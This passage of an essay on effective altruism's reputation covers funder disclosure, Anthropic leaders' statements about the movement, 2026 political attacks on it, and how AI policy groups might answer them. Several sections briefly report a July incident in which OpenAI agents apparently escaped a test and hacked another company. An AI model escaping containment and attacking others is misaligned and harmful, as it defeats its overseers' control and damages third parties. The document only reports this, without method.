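
The Centre's funding limits what it can do about this. In 2024, most of it came from the Open Philanthropy team working on global catastrophic risks, and Robinson said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He wanted more events on animals and global health, and a wider mix of funders.

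Critics thought the Centre's name was part of the problem. One reply to Robinson's post quoted an analogy with an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that gets 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. It hires cardiologists, steers students into cardiology and devotes one of its main conferences to the heart. According to the analogy, all of that is fine, but the organisation shouldn't have a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine. Another critic found the principles too vague to predict anything the Centre would do, and wanted transparency added to them because the movement began by demanding it of charities. Patrick Gruban, quoted in *What do you view as core EA principles?*, thought the approach would be stronger if more people agreed on what the principles were.

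A defender replied, correctly, that a clearly stated direction was already an improvement, and the Centre kept the policy in its strategy for 2025–26 (Robinson and Howie, 2025, *Stewardship*). But the cardiology analogy is a good one, and the Centre could address much of that criticism without a new name by publishing each year the share of its programme that went to each cause and the share of its income that came from each funder.

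### Splitting the organisations

GiveWell went beyond a policy and in June 2017 separated from Open Philanthropy, which it had helped to set up. On a page it still updates, GiveWell (2017) says the two have separate money, staff and governing bodies, and that each decides how to use its own resources. GiveWell also caps the support it accepts from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses.

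If that support reached the 20% cap and then stopped, GiveWell's other supporters would have to give a quarter more to replace it (20 ÷ 80). That would hurt GiveWell but probably wouldn't close it. The Centre for Effective Altruism would be in much worse trouble if it lost a funder that supplied most of its budget.

The cap covers only GiveWell's running costs. Coefficient also supplied about 30% of the money that GiveWell granted to charities in its 2025 year, so the two remain close partners. The separation makes it harder for Coefficient to control GiveWell, but GiveWell is still part of the effective altruism movement and has never claimed to have left it.

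### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains the change without mentioning effective altruism, although people who follow the movement might guess that the organisation wanted to escape that label.

The organisation changed its name mainly because it had started to work with many donors, while outsiders still treated it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" had become awkward too, because in 2014 it referred partly to unusual transparency. Staff then published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which they later found impractical. The leadership debated a change in February 2025 and hired a naming agency, which came up with "Coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever it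 is paired with.

These reasons are plausible, since about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient may also have wanted to distance itself from the movement, but the announcement is not evidence for or against this.

The EA label has persisted since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient. Thibeau's 2026 total for "EA-aligned" grantmakers is too large to leave Coefficient out. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published about four months after the change, introduced Coefficient neutrally as a research-driven grantmaker, but a paragraph later described Open Philanthropy as its "previous incarnation" and a flagship EA nonprofit. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described Holden Karnofsky as the former leader of "a philanthropy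 dedicated to AI safety". That description fits neither of the organisations he co-founded, GiveWell, which funds global health, and Open Philanthropy, which has long supported several causes. A new name can't correct that sort of mistake, because it doesn't show readers where the money goes.

The new website may help more, since every fund now has a page that explains its work and lists the donors who agree to be named. But the selected grants on each page have replaced the single database that all the programmes shared, which will probably make it harder for an outsider to add up everything Coefficient has given to one group. An organisation that changes its name should make old records easier to find and write "formerly" and the old name beside the new one for as long as people are likely to come across the old name.

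### Separate programmes for students

The AI safety groups at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge are the best-documented attempts to separate a student programme from effective altruism. At MIT, AI safety programmes received about five applications for every one to effective altruism programmes. This is the most useful figure, but it doesn't show who joined or stayed.

One worry about splitting came up in the argument over Robinson's post, where a commenter claimed that a university usually has room for only one effective altruism group, because student interest is limited and two competing groups would both fail. An AI safety group could do the same damage if it drew on the same students. At MIT it mostly drew on different ones. If everyone applied once to each programme that interested them, at least four-fifths of the AI applicants can't have applied to the effective altruism programme.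 But good organisers are also limited in number, and application figures don't show whether the new group took organisers from the effective altruism group.

Robinson's career supports keeping the older kind of group. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and failed. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he was attracted by its search for ways to do more good, which at the time was mostly in global health. He was persuaded about AI only after that. He accepts that other people find a specific cause more exciting than abstract principles. A campus with only one kind of group will tend to lose one of these two kinds of people.

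Organisers who split a group should count regular members before and after the split, including how many attend both groups. Suppose an effective altruism group of 40 shrinks to 25, while the new AI safety group attracts 60, and 10 people belong to both. Across the campus, 75 people are now involved (25 + 60 − 10), which is 35 more than before, but the effective altruism group has lost 15. Organisers should report both that loss and the new group's size, because the loss alone would make a fairly successful experiment look like a failure.

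A single institution can support separate programmes. The Centre has supported two summits on existential security and one on effective giving, which gave specialists their own events under the same organiser. AI companies still recruit at the movement's general events. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. A student who went to learn about malaria and met the Anthropic recruiters would have good reason to think that the movement and the company are connected.

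### What Anthropic's leaders said

Daniela Amodei made three claims about effective altruism to Wired in March 2025, and a commenter on burner2's *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* responded to each. First, she said that she was no expert on it. The commenter found this hard to see as anything but a lie, given her marriage to Karnofsky. That goes too far, since people married to experts needn't be experts. Second, she said that she didn't identify with the terminology, which the commenter accepted. Third, she said her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". That was a strange thing to say about the movement, since her husband co-founded two of its best-known institutions.

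If she had stopped after the second claim, readers would have had little to refute. The other two prompted them to look for evidence, and they found plenty. The couple's 2017 wedding page said that both were "excited about effective altruism". Her brother Dario had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog and advised Open Philanthropy. Transformer later added that another co-founder, Ben Mann, had published a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports co-founder Jared Kaplan's own account of a car journey with Dario when both were doctoral students. They spent it discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

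In the same Wired article the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". According to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, which cites the Financial Times, more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so even if all 60 still worked there, they would be about 1% of the staff. By contrast, three of the seven co-founders have signed, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The pledge is a poor test of membership, because people can sign it without joining anything and can share the movement's ideas without signing. It seems fair to say that the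 ties are strong among the founders and that nobody has published good evidence about the rest of the company.

Dario Amodei denies less about his ties to effective altruism than some reports suggest. Curi and Caputo write that he has insisted he isn't a member, and The Standard writes that he "says he is not part of it". AFP's November article says that he distances himself from the movement, but a photo caption in the version carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA says he "now denies any link". Because he signed the movement's giving pledge, he can truthfully say that he isn't a member today but not that he has no link to it, and nothing quoted in these reports shows him denying any link. Spokespeople can expect some reports to turn "not a member" into "no link", and can prevent some of this by mentioning the link themselves.

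Daniela Amodei later gave TIME a better answer, comparing her position to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. *anormative's quick takes* welcomed this as a notable change from her Wired comments. One reader saw reputation management after FTX, with no change in the underlying position. Another thought ridicule had forced her to drop the Wired answer, but agreed that the new one was more accurate.

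This is weak evidence about trust. The readers were mostly forum users, who had more reason than most to resent hearing that their movement was outdated, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But the two answers did differ in how well they matched the record. TIME listed the early donations to GiveWell, the marriage and the founders' giving pledges, none of which contradicted the quotation from her that followed. The same list would have made the Wired answer look absurd. A narrower true statement won't persuade everyone, but it doesn't give a reporter a second story about whether the speaker was honest.

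Playing down a tie can also make old public facts look like secrets. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in early 2026, Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout had revealed an influence "previously kept well hidden". Much of it had been on public websites for years, but Anthropic was badly placed to point this out because its staff had told Wired that effective altruism wasn't a theme.

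Some caution about disclosure is understandable. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* thought that more effective altruists were now close to power, which gave them tactical reasons not to say what they think. Another said they were more likely to admit sharing the movement's values when an outsider mocked it. Under burner2's post, several people objected to using a wedding page as evidence, and one said that candidates had turned down leadership jobs in the movement because they didn't want the forum picking over their personal lives. Concern for privacy is a good reason to limit what an organisation publishes about its staff, but it doesn't excuse a misleading answer about the organisation.

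### A disclosure procedure

Most of the material for a good disclosure page is already in the organisation's accounts and its leaders' CVs. Someone senior should gather it, because a junior press officer may not know about an old investment or feel able to ask.

1. **List the funders.** Name everyone who supplies more than about 5% of income, with the amount, the year and what it pays for. Give former names as well. Include large gifts that the group is seeking. At Anthropic's flotation price, its founders have promised about $112 billion to charity, so a policy group that is courting them should say so whenever it writes about Anthropic.
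2. **List past affiliations.** Cover the people who make decisions, such as directors, board members and heads of research. Include jobs, board seats, investments and close family ties to any company the group writes about. Leave out junior staff, and don't ask anyone to declare a philosophy.
3. **Say which ties influence decisions, and how.** Explain who chooses the topics, whether a funder reads drafts and what work would stop if a grant ended. Robinson's remark about the animal welfare conference is a good example, because it tells readers about something his funding discouraged him from doing.
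4. **Distinguish funding from membership.** "Effective altruist donors pay for 60% of our work" and "our staff are effective altruists" are separate claims, and the group may be able to vouch only for the first.
5. **Publish before anyone asks.** Date the page, and update it after any large grant or senior appointment. Repeat the relevant part in reports where the tie matters.

Anthropic's hiring of Karnofsky shows what can happen without disclosure. He joined in January 2025 without an announcement from the company. The next month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "quietly hired" the president's husband to work on safety strategy. A short announcement wouldn't have removed the family connection, and Fortune might still have written about it, but it could hardly have called the hiring quiet.

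Transformer discloses its ties well. Its article on Anthropic's money says in brackets, when it mentions Coefficient, that this is Transformer's main funder. When the article cites the forum writer Jeff Kaufman, it adds that he has donated to Transformer's publisher. Because each disclosure appears beside the name it concerns, readers don't have to search for a separate page.

Disclosure will make some readers trust the group less, and sometimes they'll be right to. If a funder owns shares in a company that the group wants regulated, disclosing this doesn't remove the conflict. One commenter on burner2's post suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the staff who choose which groups get grants. A policy group can't set up a firewall for its funder, but it can ask whether one exists and publish the answer.

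### A draft for an AI policy group

Imagine a group with nine employees. Coefficient Giving supplies 60% of its income, two of its staff came from effective altruist organisations, and several, including the director, reject the label. Its disclosure could read:

> Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, provided 60% of our income in 2026. It pays for our research on AI testing, which we would have to cut if the grant ended. Our director decides what we recommend, and no funder sees our reports before publication. Two of our nine staff used to work for effective altruist organisations, and several of us, including our director, don't consider ourselves effective altruists.

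The first sentence gives the fact most likely to become a news story, and it is accurate even if quoted alone. Admitting in the second sentence that the grant affects which work gets done is much more believable than just claiming to be "fully independent". The last sentence mentions the director's past jobs before the rejection of the label, so that nobody can accuse the director of using the rejection to hide the jobs.

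Every detail has to be true of the group that uses it. If Coefficient does comment on drafts, the second sentence should end "our director decides what we recommend, after Coefficient has commented on drafts". If that looks embarrassing, the group should change the arrangement with its funder and keep the sentence until then.

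## Answer officials and campaigners who use the name as an attack

In 2026, senior figures around President Trump began using "effective altruism" as an insult for people who want to slow or regulate AI. Replying well means admitting the real links, correcting the false claims and then addressing the argument about AI. Each of the best-known replies so far has left out at least one of these steps.

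### How the campaign developed

The first big attack of the year grew out of a dispute over how the US military could use Claude. In February, as Singer recounts, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that work without human intervention. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and ordered his department to label it a supply-chain risk. *Department of War*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces his statement in full. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose, but offered no evidence that the movement had influenced Anthropic's decision. One forum member pointed out that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because the technology wasn't reliable yet, a view people can hold without knowing anything about effective altruism.

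In March, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", attacked Humans First, the campaign against Big Tech's development of dangerous AI. He shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called the group "a censorship power play". According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, the post got over 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) had already covered Sacks's theory that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning Americans against AI.

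The dispute became much bigger on 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He hoped American AI companies would agree to slow down together, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* does not mention effective altruism. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

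Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk broadly agreed. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax". By 15 September a defence department account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected these remarks, and *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) said the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

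The following week, a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. Singer gives its title as roughly "Effective altruism: opposition research file". Curi and Caputo reported that a Trump political adviser who didn't work for the White House wrote it, so it was not an official document. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei.

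Attacks since then have come from several directions. A Palantir executive quoted by Yáñez-Richards, writing for the news agency EFE, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth. After Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted that they would use AI laws to build "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

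### The case behind the slogans

The critics have a much better argument than "Americanism, not effective altruism". They argue that a small, rich network shapes AI policy while appearing to outsiders to be many independent voices.

Humans First is their best example. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that in January two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became the group. The Center, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, lent the new group money to get started. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel complained that the group presented itself as a movement of "everyday people" and left the founders off its website. An "astroturf" campaign hides its sponsors and poses as a grassroots one.

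A similar case followed in August. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes Irreplaceable, which was recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges. No donors were named on Irreplaceable's public pages. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety and had helped organise Humans First.

The Stanford Review finds the same pattern in the response to July's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into another company. About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI. Then METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an outside investigation of the incident. A senator could have read both documents without knowing that Encode and Redwood share two donors, the Survival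 and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

A senator needs to know which groups share donors to weigh their advice properly. Suppose the senator thinks it's 50–50 whether AI needs stricter rules, and then hears five groups call for them. Suppose also that each group is twice as likely to call for the rules if they are needed as if they aren't. If the groups reached their views separately, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the senator should be 97% confident that the rules are needed. If all five are repeating one funder's judgement, the odds only double, and the senator should be 67% confident. Real groups with shared donors fall somewhere in between.

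The critics are right about the hidden origins of Humans First, but they have much less evidence that the network created the opinions it promotes. Schachtel concedes that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative broadcasters who signed a declaration on AI, may well have been sincere, and writes that the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to have powerful models vetted before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Humans First organised that letter, so it isn't evidence of a separate campaign, but its signatories were hardly effective altruists. Musk fits the critics' theory even less well, since in March he spread Schachtel's essay and in September he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

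One widely quoted sum is also misleading. The Washington Examiner wrote that the movement had spent billions on shaping the debate about AI, citing a conservative group's total of $5.9 billion over six years. The whole movement gave about $3.2 billion in 2024 and 2025 together, roughly half of it to global health in 2025, and Coefficient committed only about $520 million to AI in those two years. The $5.9 billion total is plausible only if it includes a lot of spending on other causes, such as bed nets.

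### Five links, checked

The Stanford Review lists dozens of connections between effective altruism and the people who called for a slowdown. DataRepublican, a conservative online investigator who has mapped the movement's network, focuses on what effective altruists supposedly believe. Here is one claim of each kind.

| Claim | Kind of link | Is it true? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood Research's largest donors. | Funding | Yes. Coefficient committed over $70 million to Redwood in 2026. | Redwood relies heavily on a funder with ties to the movement. |
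| Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation of OpenAI's agents, used to work at Coefficient. | Employment | Yes. She worked there when it was Open Philanthropy. | One of the investigators has a personal tie to a major funder of this work. |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at EA Global in 2016. | Event attendance | Probably. The conference programme would settle it. | He had some connection with the movement ten years ago. |
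| Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has had an EA Forum account since 2014. | Forum account | Yes. Her profile is public. | Almost nothing by itself. |
| Effective altruists think any chance of extinction above zero is enough to justify acting. | Stated belief | Not as a general claim. DataRepublican quotes nobody who says it. | At most, that some members reason in a similar way. |

The funding and employment links are good reasons to read the investigation carefully, but readers don't have to rely on the investigators for evidence that the incident happened, because OpenAI disclosed it a month earlier.

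The account is weak evidence because anybody can open one. In a forum discussion of this year's attacks, one member called the effective altruist label "a liability" and said they didn't really want to belong to the club. The Stanford Review has much better evidence about Barnes, who founded an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. That shows she was committed at the time, but not what she thinks now or whether METR's work is accurate.

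DataRepublican's claim about belief contains a real philosophical objection. An effective altruist multiplies the chance of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs everything else, and nobody has to explain how it would happen. DataRepublican concludes that arguing with people who reason this way is pointless.

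The movement's spending doesn't fit this theory, because people who believed it would not have sent half their 2025 donations to global health. The 80,000 Hours framework doesn't fit it either, since it gives extinction a large but finite score. Still, DataRepublican didn't invent the tendency. MacAskill's 2012 remark that existential risk dwarfs global poverty comes fairly close to it.

A sizeable risk to people alive today is reason enough to worry about AI, so the worry doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities, either. DataRepublican accepts similar reasoning about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and thinks many conservatives would refuse a 1% risk of a leak that kills 10 million people, even if the research would probably prevent the next swine flu.

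The Stanford Review has none of the five kinds of evidence about Coxon, only timing. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Encode's general counsel was among the first three people to repost the thread, though Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance, and some campaigners may well have known what was coming. People usually release big news this way. The timing doesn't show that Coxon is an effective altruist or that anyone put him up to resigning.

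### Four ways of responding

| Response | Concedes the true links? | Corrects the error? | Answers the argument about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's essay | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Robinson's statement to AFP | Partly | Yes | No |
| Miller's call to fight back | Partly | No | No |
| Silence | No | No | No |

Peter Singer wrote the fullest public reply. He described what the movement does, including donations through GiveWell that he said should save more than 340,000 lives, and acknowledged that some members had made preventing extinction their priority. He pointed out that Alan Turing had warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s, and that most Americans now want AI development to slow down. But he left out the memo's most accurate point, that money and friendships connect the movement to Anthropic. He argued that controlling AI is now urgent and admitted that no company or country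 wants to fall behind, but he didn't say how to solve that problem.

**Zachary Robinson**, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had only a few quotations in a news story. He told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Putting the concession first works well because it makes listeners more likely to believe the correction. He then weakened his answer a little with an out-of-date claim about money. The article also doesn't mention that he once sat on a trust with power over Anthropic, which a hostile reader would bring up. His quotations don't address whether AI is dangerous.

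**Geoffrey Miller** is a conservative effective altruist and a member of Humans First, and he was open about belonging to both groups. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* (2026), he urged the movement to "fight back harder" after Sacks's post in March, and made a second appeal in September. He said he had no time to write a detailed rebuttal, and he didn't expect to persuade Trump or Sacks. His most useful suggestion was to approach conservative commentators who know little about effective altruism and might reconsider.

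Miller also complained that the movement's big organisations seemed to be "asleep at the wheel". The Centre's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the attacks seriously. Another commenter estimated that the Centre spent about 4% of its 2025 budget ($0.8–0.9 million) on marketing and communications, and thought 10–15% would be more sensible.

There is a stronger case for **silence** than the table suggests. Several people told Miller that a reply would make the attacks look more serious than they were, or invite new ones. Another commenter questioned whether this was the movement's worst publicity crisis, citing Wikipedia page views that showed less interest in effective altruism than during the OpenAI board crisis, and far less than after FTX collapsed. Miller replied that people who enjoy attacking the movement on X don't look it up on Wikipedia first.

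Miller and the people who advised silence were probably thinking of different audiences. Silence works well with the public, most of whom have never heard of effective altruism, but badly with a donor, reporter or legislator who has just read the memo and is asking about it. An organisation can use a different policy for each audience.

### What officials argue about AI

These responses barely address the officials' actual arguments. Effective altruists could do a lot of good by buying bed nets and still be wrong about AI, so an organisation that works on AI needs to answer those arguments.

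- **"The danger is a hoax."** Start with evidence that doesn't come from the movement, such as OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents. Human extinction is still a forecast, and it's better to say so than to present it as a fact. Public worry is a weaker answer. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters think AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, but voters can be wrong.
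- **"If we slow down, China wins."** This is the hardest argument to answer, and Coxon himself doubted that the world was on track to prevent a race. The answer depends on the policy. A long halt by American companies alone could well cost the United States its lead, but a short test before each release would cost much less. In Shor's polling, large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after hearing about the risk from China.
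- **"Safety rules will become censorship."** Sacks expects regulators to approve models only if companies suppress what officials consider disinformation. A vaguely written law could allow that. A good law would list the dangers that companies must test for, forbid officials to judge political content, and let companies appeal to a court. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill with such an appeal before the November election, as Freedom Bunker reports.

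Some critics call the campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). They may be right about the motive, but saying that Trump wanted to change the subject won't ease a legislator's worries about China.

### How to reply, in order

1. **Decide whether anyone needs a reply.** Answer if the attack has reached somebody whose decision matters to you, or if that person asks. Otherwise, make sure your website has the facts and get on with your work.
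2. **Read the original.** Check who wrote it and what they claimed. Someone who answers "the White House memo" as government policy, or the defence department's meme as Hegseth's own words, has made an error before getting to the subject.
3. **Choose the claim that concerns you.** A policy group doesn't need to defend everything an effective altruist has ever written about shrimp.
4. **Concede what is true, with a figure.** Put funding first, using the wording from your disclosure page.
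5. **Correct the error in one sentence.** Say what is true and leave out the insult.
6. **Answer the argument about AI.** Include the best point on the other side. If you don't work on AI, say so and stop there.
7. **Check the reply before sending it.** Each sentence should be fair if someone quotes it alone, and none should make another charity's work look foolish.

Suppose that the AI policy group with the disclosure page drafted earlier gets this email from a senator's adviser: "Isn't your group part of the effective altruist network that wants to slow us down while China races ahead?" It could answer:

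> Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, provides 60% of our income, so it's a fair question. Several of us, including our director, don't consider ourselves effective altruists, and many people who worry about AI have never heard of the movement. We want companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. You're right to worry about China. If American companies stopped for a long time on their own, they could lose their lead, and we aren't proposing that. Our test would take about a month and would cover hacking and biological weapons, not political speech. If a month seems too long, we'd be glad to discuss what could be cut.

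The group and its month-long test are invented, and a real group would need to be able to defend its own figures. Two sentences of the reply cover effective altruism and the rest cover AI, which is about right for a senator's policy adviser. The reply doesn't mention malaria, because the adviser didn't ask what else the movement does. A campus effective altruism group answering the same email should mention malaria, since the group represents the whole movement.

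### Two ways to make it worse

**Answering an attack in its own terms can spread it.** After the "Americanism" post, one effective altruist wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", and Miller signed it. The sentiment is fine, but the declaration repeats the defence department's slogan and invites readers to ask how American effective altruism is. Denials carry a similar risk. Most people have never heard the movement called a cult, and the headline "Effective altruists deny being a cult" would introduce them to the idea. Nobody seems to have tested how large this effect is for effective altruism. If the whole audience already knows the accusation, mentioning it once in neutral words is better than awkwardly avoiding it.

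Repeating the frame can also mean accepting the attackers' view of who is on which side. In the discussion of Miller's post, one member called Trump's movement "basically the antithesis" of effective altruism. Miller objected that the 77 million Americans who voted for Trump would then treat effective altruism as an enemy. His objection matters in practice because Humans First is now a conservative group, led by the Trump ally Amy Kremer. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. An AI policy group could work with her on that, but not just after telling reporters that her side is the problem.

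When Schachtel's essay spread in March, the Center for AI Safety defended its cause by disowning effective altruism, writing that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." It may have meant this sincerely, and some people in effective altruism have also argued for more distance between the two. But readers wanted to know who had started Humans First and who had paid for it, and the statement made the $12 million from Coefficient look like something to be ashamed of. The Center would have done better to explain the grants and the loan plainly.

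Charities can do the same thing to each other. A malaria charity under attack might say, "We save real children. We're not the people worrying about killer robots." An AI group might promise that it has nothing to do with shrimp. Either reply implies that the mockery was deserved but aimed at the wrong group. It can also backfire within a day if a reporter finds that both groups have the same donor. The malaria charity can just say, "We work only on malaria."

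People can still disagree in public. Singer criticised some effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, but he explained his own view of AI and didn't deny that they were part of his movement.
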